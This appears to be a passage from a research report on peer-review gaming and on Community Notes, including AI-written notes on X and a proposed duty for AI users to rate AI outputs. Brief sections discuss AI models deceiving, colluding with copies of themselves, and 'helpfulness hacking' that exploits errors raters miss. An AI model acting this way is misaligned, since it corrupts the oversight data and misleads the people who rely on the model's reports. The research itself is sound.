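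These experiments used models from 2024 and no human raters, so they cannot show whether people would stop taking shortcuts. They may also have favoured the method, because only one of the four models that supplied answers for the training experiment was instructed to deceive. Honesty here means reporting what a model believes, whether or not it is true. If most models had picked up the same false belief, their answers would still predict one another well and score highly.

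Qiu and colleagues prove their results for the case where a single model starts deceiving while the rest stay honest. They describe collusion among several models as a difficult problem that needs more research. Such collusion could arise without communication if all the participants were copies of one model, because whatever led one copy to deceive would probably affect the others too.

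## Collusion, reprisals and organised voting

A conference that accepts only some papers makes its authors rivals, and a review obligation requires them to judge one another's work. A reviewer may mark down a competing paper, or praise one by somebody who can return the favour. Training would not fix either problem, because these reviewers already know how to write an honest review.

### Marking down a rival

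Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, tested whether competition makes people review unfairly. They had 144 people draw pictures on a computer and enter them in exhibitions. In each round, reviewers scored three pictures from 0 to 10 without knowing who had drawn them. Pictures with high scores went on display. In one version of the game, each displayed picture earned a fixed sum of money, while in the competitive version the artists on display shared the reward.

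Balietti reports in The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair* that some reviewers in the competitive version deliberately gave low scores to pictures entered for the same exhibition as their own. Reviewers also agreed less with one another. The researchers then had 620 outsiders rate the pictures. Judged by those ratings, reviewers rejected more good pictures when there was competition and accepted more poor ones when there wasn't. Competition also made the pictures more varied and innovative.

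A reviewer acting alone has less to gain from unfairly marking down a paper at a large conference. If the conference accepts 5,000 of 20,000 papers, getting one good paper rejected frees a single place, which helps the reviewer only if their own paper was next in line. The temptation is stronger in a small class or grant competition, and between researchers racing to publish the same result.

*Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) studied how people cheat and whether organisers can detect it. The researchers told 55 students on a graduate AI course to cheat in a grading game. Each of the game's 20 players had a number from 1 to 20 representing the quality of their work. Each player saw the numbers of four others and ranked those players, and the game combined the rankings into a final order. The students played against honest computer players for four rounds and against one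 another in the fifth.

Half of the students whose strategy was clear began by reversing the true order, which gains nothing on average. By the fourth round, nearly all had learned to put their closest rivals last. For example, a player with a 10 would honestly rank four others as 16, 12, 7, 2, but would cheat by ranking them 2, 16, 7, 12, because 12 is the nearest rival and 2 is no threat.

To detect players who rank dishonestly to help their own work, the researchers measured how much each player's ranking helped that player's work, compared with a random ranking. They then repeated the calculation after randomly reassigning the works among the players. If players help their real work much more than the randomly assigned work, some of them are probably cheating. The researchers set the test to raise a false alarm no more than 5 percent of the time.

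| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who reversed the true order | 50% | 33% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| Students who put close rivals last | 37% | 53% | 93% | 96% | 78% |
| Cheating detected, with impartial rankings to compare | 61% | 57% | 87% | 100% | 9% |
| Cheating detected, without them | 17% | 2% | 16% | 1% | 8% |

Without impartial rankings, the test's detection rate was little higher than its false-alarm rate. Stelmakh and colleagues attribute the poor result in the last round to an unlucky allocation of players. Impartial rankings are expensive, and organisers use peer review largely to avoid paying for them. The test also can't identify who cheated, only that some people did. Since the researchers told everyone to cheat, the experiment doesn't measure how common cheating is.

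### Splitting reviewers into groups

Organisers can instead remove the reason to cheat. Suppose Carla, Dev, Eva and Finn are competing for two prizes. The organisers put Carla and Dev in one group and Eva and Finn in the other, have each group review only the other's work, and give one prize in each group. Carla's reviews help decide whether Eva or Finn wins, but they cannot affect whether Carla beats Dev. The prizes must also be split by group, because if they went to the best two of all four, Carla could still gain by marking down both Eva and Finn.

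One drawback is that the organisers no longer compare everyone's work directly. If Carla and Dev did the two best pieces, one of them still goes without a prize. With random groups of two, the best two people land in the same group a third of the time. This matters much less at a large conference. If organisers split 20,000 papers randomly into two halves and accept the best 2,500 in each, they will reject about 25 of the 5,000 best papers on average, even with perfect reviewing.

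The other cost is expertise, because the best reviewer for a paper may be in the same group as its author. Imagine three people who each write one review, where each is the only expert on the next one's work. Any split into two groups puts two of them together and loses one of the three expert reviews. Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning*, proved that if everyone writes one paper and each paper gets k reviews, the most expertise that organisers can be sure of keeping is

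(k + 1) / (2k + 1)

For three reviews, that is 57 percent. Real losses are much smaller. On ICLR 2018 data, a carefully chosen split reduced the match between reviewers and papers by 11.7 percent, and a random split by 16.8 percent. These figures are based on estimates of expertise that compare a submission's text with the reviewer's earlier papers, which is only a rough guide.

Using more groups can preserve all the expertise. With three reviews per paper, seven groups are enough in theory, but the organisers must then choose winners separately within each smaller group, which makes results less comparable.

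Co-authorship makes splitting harder because a paper's authors all have to be in the same group, along with their co-authors on other papers, and so on. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review*, found that the 489 papers submitted to ICLR 2017 formed 253 separate clusters. The largest had 133 papers, but it shrank to 18 when they removed from the reviewer pool the 50 authors with the most papers (3.5 percent of all authors).

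Xu and colleagues' approach, which excuses some authors from reviewing, may not work as well today. ICLR authors had an average of 1.3 papers each in 2017, but 1.7 in the submissions that Xing and Brian counted, so more papers are probably linked by shared authors. ICLR also now requires the most reviews from the same authors whom Xu and colleagues would excuse.

Even a successful split has limits, because Xu and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions about authorship, no method can both stop reviewers from affecting how their own papers rank and always rank one paper above another when everyone who read both prefers the first.

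### Trading favourable reviews

Splitting people into groups does not stop them from cooperating. Carla can still praise Eva's work in exchange for Eva praising hers. The split makes this safer, because Carla no longer risks losing her own prize by helping Eva.

Trading favours is also more effective than marking down rivals' papers. If one of a paper's four reviewers adds four points to an honest score, the average rises by one point. Computer scientists use the term "collusion ring" for a group of researchers who agree to favour one another's papers. Such an agreement leaves no trace in the submission, unlike the padding of author lists that Xing and Brian describe.

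Some researchers have tried to rig reviews without a partner. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenReview staff found 94 reviewer and area-chair profiles with fake identities. Dishonest researchers had posed as qualified colleagues and tried to review their own papers. Every profile had a confirmed email address, 92 of them at reputable universities, so checking email addresses is not enough to verify a reviewer's identity.

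Shah and colleagues recommend checking that reviewers wrote the papers they list, and looking closely at profiles created just before a deadline. Newcomers could ask an established researcher to vouch for them, with consequences for the researcher if the newcomer cheats. A review obligation increases the need for such checks, because it brings in many people whom the organisers don't know. But the checks make it harder for honest newcomers to take part.

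Organisers can make collusion less likely to succeed by assigning papers partly at random. With 20,000 papers and five reviews per person, a completely random assignment would give a reviewer a one in 4,000 chance of getting a particular friend's paper, but it would also give most papers to people who know little about the subject. If the organisers instead choose at random among 50 papers in the reviewer's field, including the friend's, the chance rises to one in ten.

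Conferences also have rules against collusion. NeurIPS (2026) requires people to declare employers, advisers and co-authors to avoid assigning them papers by people they know. It may reject a paper without review if someone made false declarations to influence who reviews it. Penalties for collusion include removal from the reviewing system and rejection of all the person's current papers. NeurIPS may also inform their employer and other conferences. The accused can respond, but the chairs have little time and their decision is final. The declarations don't cover strangers who agree to trade reviews.

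### When reviewers lose their anonymity

Anonymity protects reviewers from the authors they criticise. This is especially important under a review obligation, because reviewers also submit papers, and an author they have offended may review their next one.

On 27 November 2025, ICLR learned of a fault in OpenReview's software that revealed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. People may have known about the fault since 11 November. Someone had already used it to collect details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, 45 percent of the conference's total, and these details were circulating online. On the morning of 28 November, the organisers found that a commenter had posted reviewers' names on 600 papers. Outsiders harassed several reviewers and offered them bribes, and there were signs that some authors and reviewers were trying to collude.

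ICLR froze the discussion, gave every paper a new area chair and restored all reviews and scores to their state before authors replied. This undid any changes made under pressure, but also honest ones. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) found in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* that the year before, reviewers had raised 23 percent of scores after authors replied. Nearly a fifth of the papers in the top 30 percent then dropped out of that group.

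The new area chairs could still read the replies and judge how the scores might have changed. ICLR later said that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptances was similar to earlier years. This is reassuring about the conference as a whole, though individual papers may still have suffered.

ACL Rolling Review (ARR) was luckier, because its reviewers had finished nearly all their reviews when the leak happened. According to its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025), only a few late reviews could have been improperly influenced. However, someone had looked up the identity of an area chair or senior area chair on nine papers. ARR replaced these chairs so that nobody would have to fear reprisals for a negative verdict, although it had no evidence that the papers' authors were responsible. It also promised that, for the next few cycles,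 resubmitted papers would get new reviewers if the leak had exposed the earlier ones.

ACL, the association behind ARR, warned that people who used the leaked names could face bans of several years, and NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* prohibited any retaliation, online or in person. ICML doubled its donation to OpenReview, partly to pay for better security audits. Organisers can act on threats and bribes that reviewers report, but an author who retaliates months later by giving a low score is hard to distinguish from any other harsh reviewer.

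### Organised voting on Community Notes

Community Notes has no fixed number of places for notes, so raters gain nothing by blocking one to make room for their own. But they may care a great deal about the post a note corrects, and the post's author may have many followers.

In CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, describes an attempt to organise votes against a note on X. In March 2025 the X account of Shadow of Ezra, a channel on the messaging service Telegram, made an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and drugs. About three hours later, a note refuting the claim reached "helpful" status. The channel asked its over 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note "not helpful", and after about a day X no longer displayed it. The Tow Center found at least 20 other such appeals by this channel and another called The General.

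CJR reports the outcome of only the Kennedy appeal, and that note might have disappeared anyway, since Chuai and colleagues found that 30 percent of displayed notes do. But a few votes can be enough to remove a note. In X's core model, a note with 20 ratings and an average excess of 0.60 scores 0.60 × 20 / 28.97, or 0.41. Three "not helpful" ratings from people whose baseline is 0.2 would lower this to 0.36, below the 0.40 needed for display. If those three people had similar viewpoints, the bridging algorithm would attribute some of their opposition to viewpoint and reduce the score by less. The algorithm protects less against a group whose members have varied rating histories.

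Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, measured the danger by running X's published code on simulated ratings, with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters in each simulation. They set each note's true helpfulness themselves, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes. Even without dishonest or polarised raters, the algorithm withheld 30 to 40 percent of the helpful notes.

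They then added dishonest raters, who marked down notes they knew to be helpful. When about 12 percent of raters did this to every helpful note, the algorithm displayed only unhelpful notes. The dishonest raters did not need to coordinate. When they targeted only one side's notes, about 20 percent of raters could block all of that side's helpful notes while leaving the other side's almost unaffected. Polarisation among honest raters, or a habit of rating mainly one side's notes, made this easier. In the worst case, 5 percent of raters could block nine tenths of the targeted notes. The average note had 92 ratings, so 5 percent is fewer than five hostile ratings.

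In the simulations, X's filter against raters with poor records worked well while dishonest raters were rare. Once they made up around 12 percent of raters, they started to change the verdicts, so their ratings matched the verdicts often enough to pass the filter.

Unlike real raters, the simulated raters knew exactly which notes were helpful. The code also dates from June 2025, before X added the Gaussian scorer. Five percent of the 1.15 million raters in X's data at the time would be about 58,000 people, so suppressing one side's notes across the whole site would take a very large campaign. But a channel owner who wants to remove a single note needs only enough followers to outweigh the other people who rate it.

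### Defences against organised voting

X lists coordinated manipulation among the continuing challenges for Community Notes, according to the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2025). One defence is that X publishes the ratings, so anyone can search them for groups that vote together. However, campaign organisers can also use the public code to find out which tactics work, much as Truong and colleagues did.

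Truong and colleagues suggest encouraging people to rate notes from both sides, because one-sided rating made the system easier to attack. X could also watch for a sudden fall in the number of displayed notes from one side, but this requires knowing which side each note is on, and the algorithm's estimates can be inaccurate. They also suggest filtering out raters who consistently undervalue displayed notes, though this could also silence honest critics.

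The ratings X collects from people chosen at random may offer better protection, since a channel owner can't arrange for followers to be chosen. If a displayed note suddenly lost support from everyone except these raters, X could investigate before hiding it. A new note may have too few of these ratings for this to work quickly.

### Multiple accounts

A group can also give itself extra votes by running several accounts. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that to join Community Notes, people must have been active on X for at least six months and have a verified phone number and a clean record. X told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it admits applicants each week through a randomised process (openparliament.ca), so a group that wants 20 contributors may need more than 20 accounts. Meta has similar rules but accepts two-factor authentication instead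 of a phone number. Two-factor authentication makes an account harder to steal but doesn't show that its owner has no other accounts.

The review gate makes more work for a group that wants to write notes. If each account needs about 43 ratings, 20 accounts would need about 860, which would take about 29 hours at two minutes each. A language model could do them much faster. The six-month wait is the same for any number of accounts, because they can all wait at once. Someone angry about a single note will probably give up, but a political campaign or a company can prepare its accounts long before it needs them.

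A group that only wants to vote notes down doesn't have to pass the gate, because new contributors can rate immediately. Its members need good enough records to count in the second round of scoring, but X's older rules left late ratings out of those records, so followers could vote down a displayed note without hurting their records.

Earlier votes were riskier, but a patient group could still cast some of them dishonestly. If its members matched the verdict on 90 percent of their honest ratings, they could rate dishonestly about a quarter of the time and stay above the required 0.66, even if none of their dishonest ratings matched.

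Making newcomers rate more notes before they can write would burden honest people more than colluding groups, because an honest newcomer has to judge every note alone, while a group can agree on its answers once and enter them on all its accounts. Observers might then detect the group from matching ratings in X's public data, unless its members varied their answers.

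## What happened when volunteers began rating AI-written notes

Community Notes on X is the closest existing example of ordinary users supplying oversight data, because volunteers there already review AI outputs in large numbers. X admitted its first AI writer in September 2025. AI systems propose notes, and human contributors rate them the same way they rate notes by people. X then applies the same bridging algorithm to those ratings to decide which notes to show. Purple text on the rating form marks a note as AI-written. By late March 2026, contributors had rated AI notes 1.72 million times, according to the R Street Institute.

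Volunteers who rated AI-written notes did not owe those ratings in return for a note of their own. Human newcomers must earn the ability to write notes by rating other notes well, but AI writers never rate. Because AI writers use other people's reviews without providing any, X has to limit them in other ways.

### Entry checks and daily allowances

Developers connect their AI writers to X through the AI Note Writer API, an interface that lets outside programs fetch posts and submit notes. A new AI writer first submits notes that nobody rates. As Miller and colleagues explain, it gains entry when its latest 50 notes pass three automated checks:

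- At least 95 percent have links that work.
- At least 98 percent get past a filter for harassment and abuse.
- Enough of them do well on a model that predicts whether people will find a note helpful. At least 30 percent must score above the bottom fifth of past helpful notes, and no more than 30 percent may score below the bottom twentieth.

The third check is lenient. If a writer's notes were as good as past helpful notes, 80 percent would clear the higher threshold and 5 percent would fall below the lower one. Of the 65 accounts that had started the process by June 2026, 13 never submitted 50 notes, 5 failed the third check, and 15 passed but published nothing. The other 32 published notes.

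After entry, an AI writer gets a daily allowance that depends mainly on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − not-helpful notes) / all notes

The main calculation covers the last 14 days. It leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers aren't penalized for choosing obscure posts.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
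| 20% or more | 500 |

Doubling the hit rate from 10 to 20 percent therefore raises the allowance tenfold. Human notes have a hit rate of about 1.4 percent on the same measure, which would allow a writer only about five notes a day. The allowance also can't exceed five times the writer's recent daily output, and it drops to two notes a day if eight of the last ten verdicts were "not helpful".

These rules protect volunteers from having to rate large numbers of bad notes, but not large numbers of good ones. In the R Street Institute's data, AI notes received an average of 55 ratings each. At that rate, one writer using the full allowance would need about 27,000 ratings a day. If each rating takes a minute and a half, as the institute assumes, volunteers would spend nearly 700 hours a day on that writer's notes.

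X also chooses which posts AI writers can work on, whereas people can write a note on any post. It sends the AI writers lists of posts on which users have requested a note or asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether the post is true. The lists range from about 430 to about 24,000 posts a day, and an AI writer needs a good record to get the longer ones.

### How ratings could train a model

The ratings determine which notes appear, and they could also help train AI systems to write better ones. In RLCF, a method Li and colleagues proposed in 2025, a reward model learns to predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a note. When the language model drafts a note, the reward model simulates ratings from a varied group of people. The system then calculates the score the bridging algorithm would give the note if those ratings were real, and further training makes the language model more likely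 to write notes that score highly.

This would stop a model from doing well just by pleasing whichever group supplies most of the choices, as it can in ordinary RLHF.

The reward still depends on what raters like, and they can like a note that is wrong. Suppose 5 of every 100 drafts contain an error that raters can't spot. A false story can be neater than the truth, so suppose 3 of those 5 are among the 10 drafts that raters like best. A model that learns to write like the top 10 would make such errors in 30 percent of its notes instead of 5 percent. Li and colleagues call this "helpfulness hacking" and expect it to get worse as models become better at assembling evidence for almost any claim.

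One suggested remedy is to have one AI system criticize a note and another defend it while a human rater judges the argument. This might expose a misused source that the rater would not have checked. But the rater would still have to decide which system to believe, and two systems built on similar models might miss the same error.

Li and colleagues also worry that a model trained only for high scores would settle on one safe, bland style. They would also reward it for trying new approaches, which it could learn partly from notes that people write.

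### X's own AI writer

X has since built something close to this. Its Community Writer, which uses the same public interface as other AI writers, drafts notes with two versions of Grok. One of them, CN Grok, was trained further on Community Notes data to write notes like those people have found helpful. Miller and colleagues describe the training only briefly, so it is unclear whether it simulates different kinds of rater, as RLCF would. X has released the Community Writer's software, but X prohibits using its content to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, so outside developers may be unable to train an equivalent.

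Past ratings also guide the rest of the system. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note. Another predicts whether people will like a draft, and a third compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. A separate check compares pictures in the post with screenshots of the note's sources.

Most drafts never reach a human. In four weeks of June 2026, the longest list contained 682,889 posts, and the first model selected 116,649 of them. The Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 posts and submitted notes on 8,981, of which 946 got a note rated helpful. Once raters can see a note, another model checks its ratings every minute and can delete it after as few as three ratings if it seems unlikely to be rated helpful.

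| Community Writer's share, June 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Proposed notes | 41% |
| Helpful notes | 52% |
| Views of helpful notes | 55% |
| Ratings used | 22% |

Per rating, the AI writer produced nearly four times as many helpful notes as all other writers combined (52 ÷ 22, compared with 48 ÷ 78). Some of this difference is a real saving, because raters spend less time on notes that were going to fail. But a human note on a divisive post may attract hundreds of ratings because people care about the subject, and those people would not necessarily have rated something else instead.

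The filters also have drawbacks. On the longest list, the first model discards about a quarter of the posts that people went on to annotate successfully. Volunteers never rate the drafts that the later filters block, so X can't learn whether people would have liked them. Since the filters and CN Grok both learned from Community Notes data, they may miss the same problems. X could test this by submitting a small random sample of the rejected drafts.

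### Two studies with opposite results

Researchers have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether AI notes do better than human ones. The R Street Institute compared all the notes on X over seven months. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. Li and Bakker had both worked on the RLCF proposal.

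| | R Street Institute | Li and Bakker |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2025 to March 2026 | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| AI notes | 31,464, from 24 accounts | 1,614, from one system |
| Human notes | 392,451, on any post | 1,332, on the same posts |
| AI notes rated helpful | 18.0% | 13.1% |
| Human notes rated helpful | 8.9% | 18.0% |

Much of the contradiction comes from differences in the human figures. People's notes succeeded twice as often in the second study, which covered only posts that X had offered to an AI writer. Users had already asked about these posts, so the posts were more likely to need a note and to attract raters. The R Street figure for people also includes notes on posts that hardly anyone saw, and many warnings about cryptocurrency scams, which AI writers mostly leave alone. So a large part of the AI writers' lead probably comes from working on posts where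 a note was more likely to succeed.

Timing helps explain why Li and Bakker's AI notes received fewer ratings than human notes on the same posts, with a median of 22 compared with 51. X offered a post to their AI writer only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note immediately. On posts that had both kinds, 66 percent of the human notes came before the AI note.

The bridging algorithm penalises notes with few ratings. By Laprevotte's formula, a note with 51 ratings reaches the 0.40 threshold if its ratings average 0.47 above what the model would otherwise predict, while a note with 22 ratings needs them to average 0.56 above. Because AI notes had fewer ratings, they had to be rated more favourably than human notes to get the same verdict.

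Li and Bakker tried to remove this disadvantage in two ways. They first compared individual ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, adjusting for who gave each rating. AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human ones among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. The small lead on the right matters because a note needs support from both sides.

They then kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, and ran X's algorithm again. The AI notes had a slightly higher average score (0.21 against 0.18). Slightly more of them passed as helpful (2.4 percent against 1.9), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Both percentages are low because each note had lost most of its ratings.

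When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71 percent of the time. They preferred the AI note in 15.8 percent of cases and the human note in 13.2 percent. Raters therefore seem to consider AI notes about as good as human notes, and perhaps a little better.

The R Street Institute also found that, among notes with a verdict, 88.8 percent of AI notes and 68.5 percent of human notes were rated helpful. This measure excludes undecided notes, which are most of the total. It would also overstate the success of a writer that deletes failing notes before they can get a "not helpful" verdict, as the Community Writer now does.

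### What raters like and what they miss

Raters can tick reasons for their verdicts, and Li and Bakker found that they credited AI notes with good sources and unbiased language more often than they did human notes. The AI writer did cite somewhat more reliable news sites, according to outside ratings. But among unfavourable ratings, raters called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0 percent against 22.6 percent, a difference that chance could explain).

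The AI notes' advantage therefore seems to come from tone and sourcing rather than fewer errors, at least as far as raters can tell. Helpfulness hacking would produce this pattern in its early stages, but so would honest, careful writing. To distinguish the two, experts would have to check a sample of the AI notes that X displayed, as doctors did with the human notes about vaccines.

The most common complaint about AI notes is that the post didn't need one. The R Street Institute found this reason in 50.6 percent of "not helpful" ratings on AI notes, compared with 42.4 percent for human notes. One AI writer correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. Volunteers spent an estimated 6,900 hours on ratings that included this complaint.

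Raters have stopped some obvious mistakes. In late 2025 an AI writer submitted a note stating that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, although he was then in his second term, and raters kept the note from appearing. But a rejected note can still do harm. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI note that wrongly claimed a news video of a Boston protest was from 2017. X never displayed the note to the public, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

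### Notes that people help AI to revise

A low rating shows that something is wrong with an AI-written note but not how to fix it. In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which let people give both kinds of feedback. An experienced contributor flags a post, an AI system drafts a note, and others rate the draft and may suggest changes in writing. The system then determines whether to produce a new version.

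In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied all 19,146 versions the system had written by 5 May, on 10,600 posts. They used a language model to sort more than 10,000 suggestions by type, after checking that it mostly agreed with human readers.

About 40 percent of suggestions challenged a factual claim. Another 21 percent were about whether the post needed a note, and 16 percent asked for more context. About 5 percent objected to the use of AI in Community Notes. The system adopted 38 percent of criticisms of sources and 31 percent of wording edits, but only 4 percent of objections to AI and 1 percent of value judgments.

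The suggestions it adopted most often were not always the ones that helped most. De and colleagues looked at 285 revisions that used at least one suggestion and compared the note's score before and after. Three kinds of suggestion went with a clear improvement:

- Challenges to the main claim raised the score by 0.085.
- Comments on whether the post needed a note raised it by 0.086.
- Edits to the wording raised it by 0.081.

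These gains are useful, given that a note needs a score of 0.40 to appear. Criticisms of sources and requests for context had smaller effects that might be due to chance. Suggestions with a link did no better than those without one. People who rated a lot tended to give more useful suggestions, and people with extreme viewpoints tended to give less useful ones.

The second result is the most interesting, because AI writers' most common fault is writing notes that nobody needs. The system rarely acted on comments about this fault, but notes improved when it did. It may have acted only on the best comments, so acting on more of them would not necessarily improve notes as much.

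These figures don't prove that the suggestions caused the improvement. A note whose first score was low by chance will tend to score higher next time anyway, though De and colleagues allowed for the starting score. They could not compare the revisions with ones the AI made without suggestions. The raters also changed between versions. Only 41 percent of those who rated the first version also rated the second, and 22 percent rated the fifth.

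Despite the improvements, only 1.8 percent of collaborative notes were rated helpful, compared with 14.1 percent of other AI notes and 9.0 percent of human notes over the same period. If the 1.8 percent counts every version, about 345 versions earned that rating, covering at most 3.3 percent of the posts.

A lack of ratings held collaborative notes back. The typical collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, while human notes had 23 and other AI notes had 12. Each new version starts with no ratings and usually needs about ten to become helpful, so an AI system that writes five versions of a note needs about 50. De and colleagues suggest carrying earlier ratings forward and asking the people who rated one version to look at the next.

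Collaborative notes also require more from each person and involve a narrower range of people. Their raters had given an average of 936 ratings each, compared with 252 for raters of other notes, and 83 percent had already earned the right to write notes. They were also more polarised. However, about three quarters of the posts with collaborative notes had no other note, so collaborative notes may be at a disadvantage partly because few people see those posts.

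### Enough ratings in the wrong places

Volunteers on Community Notes give enough ratings overall. In the seven months that the R Street Institute studied, they gave 33.6 million ratings to 423,915 notes, an average of 79 per note, which is about eight times what a note needs. But most people rate what they come across, so the ratings are concentrated on notes about popular posts, and many other notes are missed.

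Most ratings also stop within days, as Laprevotte found, so a note that doesn't gain support quickly is likely to stay undecided permanently.

AI writers add to the queue of notes to be rated. The R Street Institute's figures work out to about 2,100 new notes a day between September 2025 and March 2026, and Laprevotte's to about 2,900 a day between November 2025 and August 2026. Ten ratings for each of those 2,900 notes would come to 29,000 ratings a day. Volunteers gave more than 160,000 a day in the earlier period, so the work is feasible if some of them will rate notes they would not have chosen.

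The R Street Institute recommends sending raters first to notes by writers with good records. It counted 7,040 AI notes that lacked ratings and estimated that 6,193 of them would be rated helpful if they got enough ratings. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because it applies the success rate of notes that received a verdict to notes that had not, and many notes stay undecided however many people rate them. If only a third succeeded, as Laprevotte's calculation for undecided notes suggests, about 2,350 would be rated helpful.

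Giving proven writers priority would also favour AI accounts, which build up a record much faster than people can. New human writers would find it harder to get the ratings they need to prove themselves.

Extra ratings would help least on the most divisive subjects. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, a rumour spread that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, reports that none of the fifty notes written to correct it won enough agreement to appear. In October, The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reported on a study by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. The study examined false claims about the US midterm elections and found that X had failed to flag 93.1 percent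 of them. By then AI was writing many of the notes that Community Notes displayed, so a greater supply of notes had not solved the problem.

DiResta, who has studied election rumours for years, also built an AI writer and met a different obstacle. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), she explains that state and local government websites often block automated visitors, so her system has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish what an election official may already have announced. Professional fact-checkers seem to see their role similarly. The 29 interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) describe AI writers as a complement to their work, not a replacement.

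### Fewer writers behind more notes

A few accounts now write most of what Community Notes displays. By November 2025, the most prolific contributor was an AI account that X had named Zesty Walnut Grackle. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, counted 1,143 notes from it in under three months, 174 of them rated helpful. The most successful human had 105 notes rated helpful, from only 443 attempts.

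CJR reported that AI writers produced between 5 and 10 percent of displayed notes each day at that time. Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent of displayed notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. The tracker *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author* shows that the share for all AI writers, including collaborative notes, peaked at 58.8 percent on 5 May. By June the Community Writer alone accounted for 52 percent.

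At first, observers did not know who ran the leading accounts, and the R Street Institute warned that a few unknown operators might introduce a consistent slant. In October 2026, DiResta reported that X itself runs the six dominant accounts. Miller and colleagues confirm that the Community Writer uses several accounts, and X's published code lists them.

This makes the system somewhat less opaque, but control is still concentrated in X, which now runs the algorithm, supplies AI writers with posts and writes about half of the displayed notes. Volunteers can reject a slanted note, but they may not notice if X's AI writer tends to avoid certain subjects. People can still write notes on subjects the AI skips. In June, 30 percent of posts with a helpful note had no proposed note from an AI.

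Miller and colleagues present AI writing as an addition to human work. Helpful notes per day rose by 86 percent in the year to September 2026. In June, 42 percent of posts with a helpful note had no note proposed by a human. They infer from this that people saw the AI note and were content with it, but some people may have stopped looking for posts to correct.

Readers got more helpful notes overall, but AI notes seem to have replaced some human ones. For every 100 helpful notes a day before AI writers arrived, there were 186 a year later. If the Community Writer still had its June share of 52 percent, everyone else wrote about 89 of those. Human writers would then have produced at least a tenth fewer helpful notes than before, and fewer still after excluding notes by other AI writers.

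People were already losing interest, so AI may not be the main reason for the fall. Indicator reported in autumn 2025 that the number of people writing notes each month had mostly declined that year. Of those who wrote their first note in early 2023, 63 percent were still active six months later, compared with 44 percent of those who started in late 2024. Having a first note published made people about 5 percent more likely to write another. If AI notes receive ratings that would otherwise have gone to human notes, fewer newcomers will get the encouragement of having a first note published.

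A fall in the number of raters would be more serious, because only raters can decide which notes appear. Enrolment rose from almost 1.3 million in autumn 2025 to 1.4 million in March 2026, but those figures include people who no longer rate.

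## Whether AI users could be required to review AI outputs

Community Notes relies on volunteers to rate what AI systems write. Another kind of site could instead require AI users to review these outputs.

Suppose a website publishes programs, articles and study guides that people have made with AI. Before a user's work appears, the user must mark six items as sound or faulty. Five are AI outputs that other users have submitted, and the sixth is a hidden test. The site passes the ratings to an AI developer as oversight data.

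Users give five useful ratings for each submission they make, and each submission needs five, so the site would have enough ratings at any size. With 10,000 submissions a day, it would collect 50,000 useful ratings. If judging an item takes three minutes, users would spend 18 minutes reviewing for each submission, or 3,000 hours a day in total.

The case for such a rule has four premises:

1. Enough people will accept the duty without leaving.
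2. They can judge the outputs.
3. Their judgments are their own.
4. The site may lawfully and fairly let a developer train on those judgments.

### What five ratings are worth

Suppose each rater is right 70 percent of the time and the raters make their mistakes independently. At least three of the five will be right with probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

If 30 percent of raters answer at random, the average rater is right only 64 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), and the majority is right 75 percent of the time. Getting the majority back to 83 percent would take eleven raters, so each user would have to do more than twice as many reviews.

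Copying works differently. The last two rows of this table assume that the copied model is also right 70 percent of the time.

| Five raters | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| All judge for themselves | 84% |
| 30 percent of raters answer at random | 75% |
| Two copy the same model | 78% |
| Three or more copy the same model | 70% |

If three of five raters copy the same model's answer, the other two can't change the majority vote. If all five copy it, the developer has collected one model's answer five times. A model that was right 90 percent of the time would be right more often than the majority of human raters, but the developer could have asked it directly.

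The calculation also depends on raters being right more often than wrong. If a polished mistake fools most people, so that each rater is right only 40 percent of the time, adding raters makes the majority verdict less accurate. The majority of five raters is right 32 percent of the time, and the majority of 21 raters is right only 17 percent of the time.

### Whether people would stay

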